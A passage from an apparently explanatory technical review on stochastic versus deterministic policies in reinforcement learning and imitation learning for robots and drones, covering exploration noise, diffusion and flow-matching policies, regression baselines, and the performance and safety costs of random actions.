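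López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, tested different colours of noise on simulated robot arms and hands. When noise alone drove an arm for 50 steps, its gripper reached an average of 24.5 centimetres from its start with white noise, 47.0 with pink and 61.4 with red. They then trained SAC with 50 exploration strategies on four tasks, using 30 random seeds for each combination, or 6,000 runs in total. They used coloured noise only to collect data and tested each policy without noise.

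The next table gives averages over the four tasks. The first two columns give the difference from white noise, in standard deviations of the white-noise runs. Jerk measures how abruptly the commands changed during training. gSDE makes the noise depend on the state and draws the noise parameters once per episode.

| Exploration noise | Learning efficiency | Final performance | Jerk relative to white noise |
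|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.5 | +0.34 | +0.09 | 0.76 |
| Pink | +0.35 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Red | +0.26 | −0.03 | 0.32 |
| gSDE | −0.75 | −0.52 | 0.44 |

Coloured noise sped up learning but didn't produce better final policies. The gain came mostly from the easiest task, moving the gripper to a target, where 44 of the 48 coloured strategies beat white noise. When the arm had to pick up a block and place it, 15 of them made learning significantly slower. For the hand, colour made no significant difference to learning. López and Cruz recommend red noise mainly because it is gentler on the robot and allows learning about as fast as pink noise does.

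*Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) concludes that the best noise colour depends on what the controller has to explore for the task. In the tunnel, which is an extreme case, a drone whose noise never changed would turn the same way at every junction, so it would try only two of the million routes.

Lasting noise can also bias what a controller learns. *Pink Noise LQR* studies linear systems with quadratic costs. For a given linear policy, the colour of the noise doesn't change the average path, but it does change the expected cost and the best policy. In the one-dimensional example, if each step's noise has a correlation of 0.5 with the last, the drone's current error helps predict the next disturbance, so the best fixed feedback corrects about 143 per cent of the error instead of 100. If the designer then switches off the exploration noise and the drone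 faces independent gusts, this overcorrection raises its mean squared error by about 22 per cent. The problem affects algorithms that score whole noisy flights. A critic like SAC's is less affected because it learns from the command the drone actually received.

### Exploring what is unknown

Noise of any colour is undirected, in that it spreads tries around the current policy whether or not the controller already knows the results. *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses the controller's uncertainty to decide what to try:

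1. Keep a probability distribution over the models that fit the data so far.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one model from it.
3. Follow the best policy for that model until the episode ends.
4. Update the distribution with what happened.

In the tunnel, each draw is a complete guess at the 20 turns that is consistent with every past flight. The drone therefore needs about 11 flights on average, as with the systematic search. It draws only once per flight, so its policy within a flight can be deterministic. As the data rule out models, the draws converge and exploration stops by itself. Computing an exact distribution over models is rarely possible with large networks, so designers often train an ensemble and pick one member to follow for each episode.

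*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) explains why an entropy-based policy can overlook what is unknown. A problem like the paper's has 100 actions. One gives a reward of 1, 98 give 0.99, and the last gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal chance. Trying the last action once reveals which reward it gives, and in a long run this is well worth the possible loss.

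The last action's average value is 0, so a maximum-entropy policy tries it about once in 267 choices at a temperature of 1, and about once in 2 million at a temperature of 0.1. Thompson sampling draws the favourable model half the time, so it needs two draws on average to try the action. The maximum-entropy policy would try the action equally often if its reward were 2 or −2 at random on every try, when there would be nothing to learn. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that such a policy can explore efficiently if its action values include a suitable bonus for uncertainty.

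With the ensemble-controlled noise described earlier, uncertainty only partly guides exploration, because it sets the size of the noise but not which actions the controller tries.

### When simple noise is enough

Undirected noise can be as good as anything else if every small movement teaches the controller what it needs to know. Linear-quadratic control is the best-understood case. Suppose the drone's designer doesn't know a or b in

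x′ = ax + bu + w.

If the controller always sends u = −kx, then x′ = (a − bk)x + w, and the data can only be used to estimate the combination a − bk. With k = 0.5, the drone moves identically whether a and b are 1 and 1 or 1.5 and 2, but the feedback gain that cancels the error is k = 1 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Gusts don't help, because the command is always proportional to the drone's position. Adding a little independent noise to u makes it possible to estimate a and b separately. Alternating between two values of k would also work, so the variation doesn't have to be random.

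*Regret* is the total extra cost a controller incurs compared with one that knew the model from the start. Noise with variance s² adds a cost proportional to s² at each step. After some time, the squared error in the estimated model is roughly inversely proportional to the total noise variance so far. The best feedback minimizes a smooth cost function, so a small error in the feedback adds a cost proportional to the square of that error.

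Set all these constants to 1 and let the noise variance at step t be 1/√t. The total variance after t steps is then about 2√t, and the model error costs about 1/(2√t) per step. Adding the cost of the noise and summing over T steps gives a regret of about

3√T.

That is 300 over 10,000 steps, or 0.03 per step, and the average keeps falling. If the noise never shrank, its cost would grow in proportion to T. If its variance fell as 1/t, the drone would learn too slowly, and the cost of its model errors would grow almost as fast as T.

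Simchowitz and Foster (2020) prove in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate in general. They analyse a simple approach in which the controller treats its estimated model as exact and adds Gaussian noise to its commands. This achieves the best possible dependence on T and the number of commands, up to logarithmic factors. A linear system has no equivalent of the tunnel's dead ends, because what the drone learns from small movements near its target also holds far from it.

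### Faster control loops

The drone in the first example chose 50 commands a second. Choosing commands more often can make learning harder, even though it should allow finer control. Over a short step of length h, the reward is proportional to h, while random gusts move the drone by an amount proportional to √h. An algorithm that learns from one step at a time therefore has to find a small signal in much larger noise. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with the usual scaling, the variance of its gradient estimates grows as 1/h. Going from 50 to 5,000 commands a second would multiply that variance by 100.

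Their algorithm, CT-DDPG, trains a deterministic policy but still explores by adding Gaussian noise. It learns from several steps at a time. They argue that stochastic policies also cause problems at high frequencies because they send irregular commands and require the algorithm to average over many possible actions at each state. The stochastic method they compared it with drew 20 actions for each state in every update.

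In a linear-quadratic test, a stochastic method designed for that problem learned faster than CT-DDPG with steps of 0.001, but its performance deteriorated when the steps were shortened to 0.00001. CT-DDPG, which learned from 100 steps at a time, was more robust to the change. In simulations of a pendulum and three walking or running robots subject to random forces, CT-DDPG did better than DDPG, SAC and a continuous-time stochastic method in most settings. Its lead grew as the steps got shorter or the forces got stronger.

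Only part of this advantage comes from the deterministic policy. CT-DDPG also converged more slowly with one-step learning when steps were short and noise was strong. Multi-step learning helped the stochastic method too, though it remained less stable than CT-DDPG. The stochastic policies also had a fixed entropy coefficient of 0.1, so they were trained to maximise a slightly different objective. *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to large populations in which everyone's actions affect everyone else. In these populations, randomising the actions changes the system that the controllers are learning about.

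### Training humanoid robots

Deterministic and stochastic training have recently been most closely matched on humanoid robots, where each has led at some point. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) ran TD3 in many simulations at once, with large batches of data and a distributional critic. FastTD3 solved a range of tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor, including some of a kind that earlier algorithms had failed to solve in 48 hours. FastSAC, a version of SAC they built in the same way, was slower and often unstable. They suggested that entropy is hard to maximise when a robot has many joints, and that randomness across the parallel simulations makes up for TD3's weak exploration by making the data more varied.

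Later that year, the ranking partly reversed. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, stabilised FastSAC by normalising the signals inside its networks, averaging its two critics instead of using the lower one, and limiting its early exploration by capping σ at 1 and starting the temperature at 0.001. Both algorithms then learned to walk on rough ground, under random pushes, in 15 minutes on one graphics processor. FastSAC did slightly better than FastTD3 in several walking tasks and learned a two-minute dance faster, so the original gap had come largely from tuning.

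*FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that multiplies the noise in each joint by a learned weight. The weights must average 1, so more noise in one joint means less in others. In a basketball task with 61 action dimensions, the policy put up to eight times the normal noise into joints such as the left thumb. It kept the legs, torso and right arm almost deterministic as the ball hit the robot. It scored about 1,030, against about 500 for FastTD3, which hit the ball and then fell over. On a difficult balancing task, it scored 3.5 times as much as FastTD3.

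Ordinary SAC should already do some of this, because the formula σ² = α/(2k) gives less noise to joints where errors matter more. Xue and colleagues argue that standard policies fail to make this distinction when there are many joints. Removing the learned weights lowered performance across 12 tasks, which supports their design. But the version without the weights still often beat the standard algorithms, probably because of a better critic, so the comparison with FastTD3 doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

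*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger version of SAC on more than 60 tasks. This version learned reliably on tasks where FastTD3 often failed, and it trained a real humanoid's walking policy in about 20 minutes of simulation, versus three hours for PPO. Its networks and training methods differ from FastTD3's in many ways, but the tests of its exploration changed one thing at a time. Varying the target standard deviation of the actions from 0.05 to 0.25 made little difference to the final scores. Holding each random draw for several steps mattered more; without it, learning was slower and scores were lower.

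Two direct comparisons from late 2026 differ on which algorithm is best. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 13 human movements, with five seeds for each movement and algorithm. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) trained a simulated runner without recordings to copy.

| Test | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LocoMuJoCo*, average training return | 1,080 | 1,260 | 1,530 |
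| *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, distance in 10 seconds | about 100 m | about 100 m | about 60 m |

The imitation scores come from training, so each algorithm's exploration noise may have made them worse. All three algorithms also used the same settings file, which may have suited PPO best. In the sprinting test, the deterministic TD3 and the stochastic SAC did equally well, and both beat PPO, which is also stochastic. This suggests that how an algorithm uses its data can matter more than whether its policy is random. TD3 and SAC reuse stored experience, while PPO needed 24 times as many simulated steps for each training iteration.

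## Do controllers trained on demonstrations need to output a distribution of actions?

A controller that copies human demonstrations can fail if it averages actions that would each work on their own. Having it output a distribution of actions is one way to prevent this. On most standard robot tasks, though, a deterministic policy with the same network does about as well.

In *imitation learning*, a controller learns from recordings of an expert doing the task. Santana explains that it needs no reward because the gap between its behaviour and the expert's serves as the training signal. The simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation.

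### The average of two good routes

Suppose a tree stands in a drone's path. Half of the pilots who recorded demonstrations steered left (−1) and half steered right (+1). If the network outputs u, its average squared error is

½(u + 1)² + ½(u − 1)² = u² + 1.

This is smallest at u = 0, so the drone flies into the tree.

Making the policy random isn't enough to fix this. A single bell curve fitted to the same data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the drone hits the tree whenever it steers between −0.5 and 0.5, it will hit the tree on about 38 per cent of draws from that curve. The distribution needs two peaks, or *modes*. *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026) describes one classical option, a mixture density network, which outputs several bell curves and a weight for each.

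A deterministic policy that always steers right also clears the tree. Sometimes changing the training loss is enough to produce one. Minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error makes a network predict the median rather than the mean. If 60 per cent of the pilots went right, the median is +1. With an even split, however, every value from −1 to 1 gives the same error, so this loss doesn't prevent the network from hitting the tree.

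### From noise to an action

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted a technique from image generation to robot control. During training, they add random noise to a recorded sequence of actions. The network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence, the robot's observations and the noise level. The trained robot then reverses the process:

1. Fill a sequence of future commands with random numbers.
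2. Have the network estimate the noise in the sequence, given the current observations.
3. Subtract part of that estimate and add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a clean sequence remains.
5. Carry out the first few commands, then observe again and start over.

A faster variant, DDIM, adds no fresh noise in step 3, so the first draw determines the result.

*Flow matching* is a close relative that is easier to write down. It mixes a recorded action a with random noise z:

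x = (1 − τ)z + τa,

where τ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the direction a − z from x, τ and the observation. To choose an action, the robot draws z and follows the predicted direction from τ = 0 to τ = 1. For the tree, the ideal prediction is

v(x, τ) = [tanh(τx/(1 − τ)²) − x]/(1 − τ).

The tanh term is the average steering of the pilots, weighted by how well each route fits the current x. It starts at 0, the average of both routes, and moves towards −1 or +1 as τ grows. From z = 0.5, four equal steps take the steering command through 0.50, 0.38, 0.31, 0.42 and 1.00, so the drone goes right. From z = −0.5, it goes left. Flow matching minimises a squared error, as plain regression does, but its random start determines which route the drone takes. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's ability to represent several routes to this random start.

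A start at exactly 0 stays at 0. With four steps, the 4 per cent of draws that start within 0.05 of zero also end between −0.5 and 0.5 and hit the tree. Smaller steps shrink this range of starts, but a tiny change in the noise must then switch the drone from one route to the other. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this trade-off. If a policy's output changes only slowly with the noise, the policy can't give substantial probability to many widely separated actions. On the paper's two hardest simulated tasks, with 16 routes each, generative policies covered nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37 to 52 per cent of runs.

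Drawing a whole sequence of commands at once, called an *action chunk*, also matters. If the policy drew each command separately, the drone might steer left, then right, and hit the tree. Chi and colleagues saw similar switching when a robot had to go around a block to push it. An earlier method, BET, did not stick to one side, while Diffusion Policy picked one side in each run and kept to it.

### What the distribution represents

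The distribution approximates the experts' actions given the robot's observation. Datres and colleagues list three reasons why experts' actions may differ for the same observation: different styles, equally good choices, and factors missing from the observation. As an example of the third, suppose there is a wire on one side of the tree that the pilots could see and always avoided, but the drone's camera can't detect. If the wire is equally often on either side, the recordings again show an even split. A drone that samples from this split will fly into the wire half the time.

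Environment noise doesn't widen the distribution of actions a policy learns if the experts always respond to a given state the same way. Chi and colleagues show this for a linear system with Gaussian disturbances and an expert that uses fixed feedback. A diffusion policy that predicts one action at a time recovers that feedback exactly, however strong the disturbances are. The spread of the actions also doesn't measure model uncertainty, just as it doesn't in policies trained by reward.

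Sampling from the learned distribution can increase error when a controller plans a chunk of several actions at once. In the one-dimensional example, where x′ = x + u + w, the expert's first command cancels the drone's current error and the second cancels the gust that came in between. The second command in the recordings therefore varies as much as the gusts do. A drone that plans both commands together can't observe that gust first, so if it samples the second command from this distribution, the command is unrelated to the actual gust and adds error. With gusts of 0.3 metres, the mean squared error after two steps is 0.27 square metres if the drone samples the second command, 0.18 if it uses the average second command, which is zero, and 0.09 if it observes again before choosing.

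### What the 2023 results compared

Chi and colleagues tested Diffusion Policy on 15 tasks from four benchmarks and reported an average improvement of 46.9 per cent over the best earlier methods. In one test, a real robot had to push a T-shaped block into place and then move its arm out of the way. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for the best version of LSTM-GMM and 0 per cent for the best version of IBC. They attributed the method's performance to its ability to represent several modes, along with its long action sequences and stable training.

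Those baselines can also, in principle, represent several modes, since LSTM-GMM outputs a mixture of Gaussians and IBC learns a score for every possible action. The comparison therefore showed that diffusion worked better than other ways of representing a distribution. Because neither baseline is plain regression, it didn't show whether a robot needs a distribution at all. The view that it does is still common. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes deterministic regression as limited in capturing diverse valid behaviours.

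### The same networks without the distribution

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, made the missing comparison between flow and regression policies on 28 benchmarks. They took networks designed for generative policies and trained them as regression policies by fixing the noise input at zero. On most tasks the two did about equally well. Flow policies led by more than 5 per cent on only a few tasks, which required high precision, such as careful insertion. The choice of network mattered much more than the choice between flow and regression.

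They then tested whether several modes could explain the remaining gap. In states where two routes should be equally good, the flow policies' sampled actions formed a single cluster. Replacing a random draw with the average of 64 draws hardly changed the results:

| Task | Random noise | Noise fixed at zero | Average of 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
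| Kitchen tasks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hanging a tool | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

For the drone and the tree, both replacements would cause a crash every time or almost every time. Pan and colleagues suggest that real recordings rarely contain such conflicts, because two demonstrations seldom pass through nearly the same observation. A deterministic policy can then learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one. On the kitchen tasks, deterministic policies completed the steps in as wide a variety of orders as stochastic ones.

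In a further test, they recorded new demonstrations from a flow policy with its noise fixed at zero. Flow's lead over regression shrank from 20 percentage points (78 against 58 per cent) to 8 (72 against 64). The remaining lead can't come from representing several modes, because the new expert was deterministic. The drop may mean that variation among the human demonstrations explained part of the original lead, but the new recordings may also have been easier to copy for other reasons.

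To find out what else helps, Pan and colleagues built a deterministic alternative, the minimal iterative policy (MIP). It makes a first guess and then refines it:

a₀ = π(o, 0, 0), a = π(o, 0.9a₀, 0.9).

The second input is a draft of the action, and the third tells the network which step it is on. Training minimises the sum of two squared errors,

‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²,

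where a is now the expert's action and z is random noise. The noise teaches the network to repair imperfect drafts. MIP matched flow policies across the benchmarks with two passes through the network instead of nine. Training with noise but only one step did no better than regression, and using two steps without noise did worse.

All these methods had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, so MIP and flow did not copy the experts more accurately in familiar states. But when Pan and colleagues pushed the robot slightly off course, the actions of MIP and flow policies stayed closer to combinations of expert actions from nearby states. Pan and colleagues don't know why two-step training has this effect.

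MIP doesn't solve the averaging problem. When the pilots are evenly split between the two routes, its first guess is 0, which is halfway between them. The second step starts from that midpoint, which favors neither route, so the drone still hits the tree.

### Demonstrations with several routes

Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct actions experts took in similar states. On five standard simulation benchmarks, the averages were between 1.0 and 1.2, and regression stayed competitive. Earlier work had used several of these benchmarks to test whether policies could represent multiple modes.

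The result was different where several routes really existed. On four simulated navigation tasks, each with 2 to 16 routes, regression followed the average path and never succeeded. Datres and colleagues also recorded a surgical robot grasping tissue in two ways. They estimated 1.5 modes over short action sequences and 2.3 over longer ones. Regression averaged the two ways of grasping and failed every time.

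Another policy trained on the tissue task lost one of the two ways of doing the task during training, yet it still succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts. It could no longer reproduce the experts' distribution, but the action it produced worked. The evidence from the two papers is therefore compatible. Regression fails when averaging produces a bad action, but this is rare on the benchmarks that made generative policies popular.

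### Small errors that grow

Another argument for generative policies applies even if every expert always does the same thing. A copied policy makes small mistakes, which lead it to states that the recordings don't cover, where it makes further mistakes. This is called *compounding error*.

Suppose all the demonstrations follow one straight line, so they never show how to correct a sideways error. One policy trained on them might make sideways errors grow by 10 per cent per step, which would turn an error of 1 millimetre into one of nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. Another might make them shrink by 10 per cent per step, so that the error almost disappears. The two policies would look equally accurate on the demonstrations.

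Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learned controller's errors can compound even in systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance. They construct tasks with a smooth, deterministic expert where any smooth, deterministic, memoryless copy makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the recordings. Adding the same amount of noise to its actions in every state doesn't help.

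The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, whose recordings are indistinguishable. Each expert's feedback stabilises its own system but destabilises the other. A controller that did nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't copy either expert. A smooth policy that copies either expert well must therefore destabilise one of the systems. With discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, a policy can match the expert exactly, and earlier work shows that errors then grow at most polynomially.

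This proof does not cover policies that change abruptly between nearby states, use memory, or vary their randomness strongly with the state, as diffusion policies can. Nor does it cover policies that output chunks of actions, because the robot then carries out several commands without reacting to its own errors, which gives a stable system time to settle. In a simulation of one such task, plain regression drifted far off course, a diffusion policy drifted less, and diffusion with chunks of four or eight actions did better still, but every learned policy eventually did worse than sending no commands.

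Simchowitz and colleagues therefore give a reason to use more complex policies, but not necessarily random ones, since a deterministic policy can also output chunks. They also prove that plain behavioural cloning avoids the problem if the experts' recordings cover a wide enough range of states around the usual path. But if the system is unstable by itself, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid the problem in every case.

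### Robot foundation models

The largest robot policies are vision-language-action models, which add an action output to a network trained on images and text. Many still generate actions from noise. *ScaleVLA* (2026), with 552 billion parameters, uses flow matching to turn noise into each action chunk in four steps. *A1* (2026) has a flow-matching version and a regression version. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that choosing between the two methods requires evidence from each task.

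Pan and colleagues included one such model, π0, in their comparison. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared different outputs on another model. Both studies used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table gives the average success rate (%) over LIBERO's four groups of ten tasks.

| Output | Pan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
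|---|---|---|
| Regression, squared error | 90.6 | 96.0 |
| Regression, absolute error | 85.4 | 97.3 |
| Flow matching | 92.5 | 96.3 |
| MIP | 92.7 | Not tested |
| Median of predicted quantiles | Not tested | 99.3 |

Regression with absolute error did worst in one study and beat flow matching in the other, so the details of training matter at least as much as the type of output. Datres and colleagues estimate that LIBERO's demonstrations have barely more than one mode, so results on LIBERO also provide little evidence about tasks with several routes.

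The best method in the table learns a distribution but acts deterministically. It predicts 21 quantiles for each number in the action chunk and sends the middle one to the robot. Predicting only the median gave 97.5 per cent, lower than the full method, so learning the other quantiles improved the robot's actions. Wang and colleagues argue that learning quantiles close to the median makes the median's training updates less noisy. On two real tasks, the method succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, against 58.5 per cent for π0.5, a flow-matching model.

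Taking the median doesn't solve the problem of the tree. Wang and colleagues trained each type of output on just two demonstrations, which passed an obstacle on opposite sides. The median, both regression methods and flow matching never succeeded, even though flow matching can in principle represent both routes. Two ways of drawing at random from the predicted quantiles succeeded in 6 and 13 per cent of attempts. Without the obstacle, the median and both regression methods always succeeded, while the two ways of drawing from the quantiles succeeded in 92 and 95 per cent.

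Jia and colleagues take a middle position with a policy that starts from a mixture of random noise and the robot's own recent movements. A small network sets the proportions, and it learns to use more noise where demonstrations with similar recent movements later diverged. The policy is therefore random at a fork in the route and nearly deterministic in a narrow passage. On four real tasks, it raised average success by about 17 per cent compared with flow matching and cut the time to compute an action by 83 per cent.

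A designer can also make a trained generative policy deterministic by giving it the same starting noise every time. In the tree example, fixing z at 0.5 makes the drone go right on every flight. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) tried many candidates for the starting noise, kept the one with the highest reward, and tested it from new starting positions. The fixed noise beat fresh random noise on 46 of 51 tasks, by up to 79 percentage points in simulation. Part of that gain comes from the search, which used rewards that were not used to train the original policy. The search worked because the trained policy already contained many different behaviours to choose from.

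## What does randomness cost in use, in performance and in safety?

Most designers avoid the drawbacks of random actions in use by switching the noise off after training. The controller then sends its mean command or, if there are only a few possible actions, takes the most probable one. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) find this practice in widely used software libraries and benchmarks. They explain that random controllers typically don't meet the reliability, safety and traceability standards for self-driving cars, factories and robots. But training chose the policy for how well it performs with noise, so it may not be the best policy once the noise is switched off.

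### What the switch can lose

Let J₁(θ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ when it adds noise of standard deviation σ to every command, and let J₀(θ) be the return of the same policy without noise. Training maximises J₁, but the operator gets J₀. Montenegro and colleagues prove that

|J₀(θ) − J₁(θ)| ≤ Lσ√d,

where d is the number of commands sent at each step, and L limits how much the return can change, over a whole flight, per unit of change in the commands.

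With its noise switched off, the trained policy falls short of the best deterministic policy by at most 2Lσ√d. Adding noise to the best deterministic policy lowers its performance by at most Lσ√d. The trained policy with its noise on performs at least as well as that noisy policy, and switching its noise off lowers performance by at most another Lσ√d. In one constructed problem the loss is at least 0.28Lσ√d, so in general it can grow in proportion to σ.

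Suppose a drone inspecting a wall earns a reward of u for a command u up to 1. Beyond 1 it scrapes the wall, and the reward falls nine times as fast as it rose. The best command is 1, which earns 1. With noise of σ = 0.1, the best mean is 0.87, which overshoots on a tenth of draws. This policy earns 0.82 with its noise on and 0.87 with its noise off. Switching off the noise helps, but the drone still stays farther from the wall than it needs to. If it had trained with σ = 0.01, it would have learned a mean of 0.99.

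The cost function in the earlier example of cancelling the last gust was a symmetric parabola, so noise didn't move the best mean and the switch loses no performance. The ledge that a drone clears only with a command of 0.3 or more is the opposite extreme. A tiny change in the command can change that reward from 0 to 1, so no finite L exists and the bound doesn't apply.

### How much noise to train with

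Less training noise brings J₁ closer to J₀, but it also makes learning slower. Montenegro and colleagues calculate the trade-off for a basic policy gradient method with a fixed σ. If the rewards and dynamics vary smoothly with the commands, the number of flights needed to bring the training error down to ε grows in proportion to

1/(σ²ε³).

The switch then adds an error proportional to σ. To make the total error shrink with ε, the designer has to shrink σ in proportion to ε, and the number of flights grows as 1/ε⁵. Halving the error then takes 32 times as many flights, compared with 8 times if σ stays fixed. Without the smoothness assumption, it takes 128 times as many. The analysis also allows for a further error from local optima, which more flights may not remove. These formulas are meant to show that training with noise can find the best deterministic policy, and Montenegro and colleagues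 advise against using them to set σ.

The analysis also covers noise in the policy's parameters, drawn once per flight. In that case, d in the bound is the number of parameters instead of the number of commands. Parameter noise suits long flights and policies with few parameters, while action noise suits short flights and policies with many parameters.

Their experiments used three simulated robots, linear policies and five noise variances from 0.01 to 100, with five runs for each setting. As the theory predicts, the gap between noisy and noise-free returns grew with the noise. But the smallest variance never produced the best deterministic policy:

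| Robot | Best variance for action noise | Best variance for parameter noise | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 10 | Parameter noise |
| Hopper | 10 | 1 | Action noise |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 1 | Action noise |

Swimmer had the longest runs and the fewest parameters, so these results also fit the predicted difference between the two methods.

### Switching off noise under a budget

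Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend this analysis to *constrained MDPs*, where each action has one or more costs as well as a reward, and the expected total of each cost must stay within a limit. Their algorithm, C-PG, gives each cost a weight λ. It raises the weight when the policy exceeds the limit, lowers it when the policy is under, and trains the policy on its reward minus the weighted costs.

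Switching off the noise now changes both the reward and the costs. The bound on the change in this combined score is

(1 + sum of the prices) × Lσ√d,

so the switch can matter more when a budget is hard to meet and its price is high.

They tested this on a version of Swimmer that limited the energy used by its commands. They trained with noise variances from 0.01 to 1, for 3,000 updates of 100 runs each, then switched off the noise. The difference in energy use between the noisy and noise-free policies grew with σ, whether the noise was in the actions or the parameters. The difference in reward also grew with action noise, but with parameter noise it grew only when the policy had learned to swim reasonably well. An intermediate σ gave the best deterministic policy that stayed within the energy limit.

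If the cost is the square of the command, action noise with variance σ² adds σ² to the expected cost at every step, so removing the noise saves energy. In a linear-quadratic test with a cost on commands, switching off the noise reduced the cost enough that the deterministic policies consistently stayed within the budget.

### When switching off the noise hurts

A controller that learned with random actions doesn't always perform best when it plays deterministically. *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds* (Jang, Yang and Choi, 2025) reports tests of 40 PPO agents, five trained on each of eight Atari games. Each agent played 100 episodes under each of eleven rules for choosing actions. One rule always took the most probable action. Five divided the network's raw scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities. At T = 1 the agent acts as it did in training, and lower temperatures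 make it less random. The remaining rules flattened the probabilities in another way, removed the least likely actions, or did both.

| Game | Deterministic | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Breakout | 154 | 198 | 242 | 205 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
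| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 |

A random rule had the highest average in five of the eight games, and the deterministic rule had the highest in Boxing, Pong and Qbert. This count favours randomness because it compares the best of ten random rules with a single deterministic one on the same episodes. The best random rule led by 57 per cent in Breakout and 37 per cent in Kung-Fu Master, but by only about 2 to 3 per cent in Enduro and Freeway. Keeping all of the training randomness (T = 1) was worse than playing deterministically in five of the eight games.

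Jang and colleagues suggest that a little randomness gets agents out of repetitive loops. The agents see only the last four frames, so a deterministic policy can get stuck when different situations look alike, as in the earlier example of two blank walls. Early tests of DQN on Atari included a small share of random actions, such as 5 per cent, to prevent these loops. The explanation is plausible for Breakout, where the random rule at T = 0.5 also made scores less variable and raised the lowest from 6 to 22. But the study didn't count loops or give the agents more memory, so it doesn't test the explanation.

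The paper also attributes the damage from high randomness to PPO's critic, which predicts the return from each state. In Kung-Fu Master at T = 2, when an agent took one of its least likely actions, the outcome was on average 10.7 below the critic's prediction. But PPO doesn't use its critic to choose actions after training, so errors in the critic can't lower the test score. The critic also predicts the average result of the policy's usual actions, so an unusually bad action should fall short of that prediction even if the critic is perfect. The result may show only that the agents correctly gave bad actions a low probability.

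The study covers one algorithm and games with 3 to 18 possible actions, so it gives no direct evidence about a drone with continuous commands. It recommends starting with a deterministic or nearly deterministic rule and tuning the amount of randomness on episodes set aside for that purpose.

### Rare draws become common

Averages can hide the most serious cost of random actions. A Gaussian draw lands more than four standard deviations from its mean only about once in 15,800 draws. But a drone that chooses 50 actions a second makes 180,000 draws an hour for each rotor, so this happens

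180,000 × 0.0000633 ≈ 11

times an hour. With four rotors and independent noise, it happens about 46 times an hour.

| Margin on either side of the mean | How often one rotor's command exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 3σ | Every 7 seconds |
| 4σ | Every 5 minutes |
| 5σ | Every 10 hours |
| 6σ | Every 2,800 hours |

Most of these draws do no harm, because each command lasts a fiftieth of a second and the drone's inertia smooths out its effect before the next command corrects it. The danger is greatest when an action can't be undone, such as releasing a load or closing a gripper on something fragile.

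Action noise also makes large errors from other causes more frequent. In the earlier gust example, it raised the typical error from 0.30 to 0.36 metres. If there is a wall 1.2 metres from the target, the gusts alone push the drone into it only when the error reaches four standard deviations. With action noise included, 1.2 metres is only 3.3 standard deviations, and the drone hits the wall about 14 times as often. A modest rise in the typical error can therefore mean a much larger rise in crashes.

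### Bounded noise

A designer can prevent extreme draws by limiting the noise, for example by redrawing any value more than 2σ from the mean. This discards about 5 per cent of draws and reduces the standard deviation of the noise by 12 per cent, so the controller can still explore. A squashing function protects much less, because it only keeps commands within the motors' limits, which still allow full power in the wrong direction.

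Bounded noise can still accumulate if successive draws push the same way. Suppose the noise moves the drone by at most b at each step and the controller corrects a fraction c of its error each time. In the worst case, the noise alone can push the error up to

b + (1 − c)b + (1 − c)²b + … = b/c.

If b is 0.4 metres and the controller corrects 62 per cent of each error, as in the earlier example with a penalty on effort, the limit is about 0.65 metres. A designer can therefore add 0.65 metres to the drone's distance from the wall to cover all the drift that bounded noise can cause, whereas Gaussian noise could exceed any fixed margin.

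### Correcting the action before it reaches the motors

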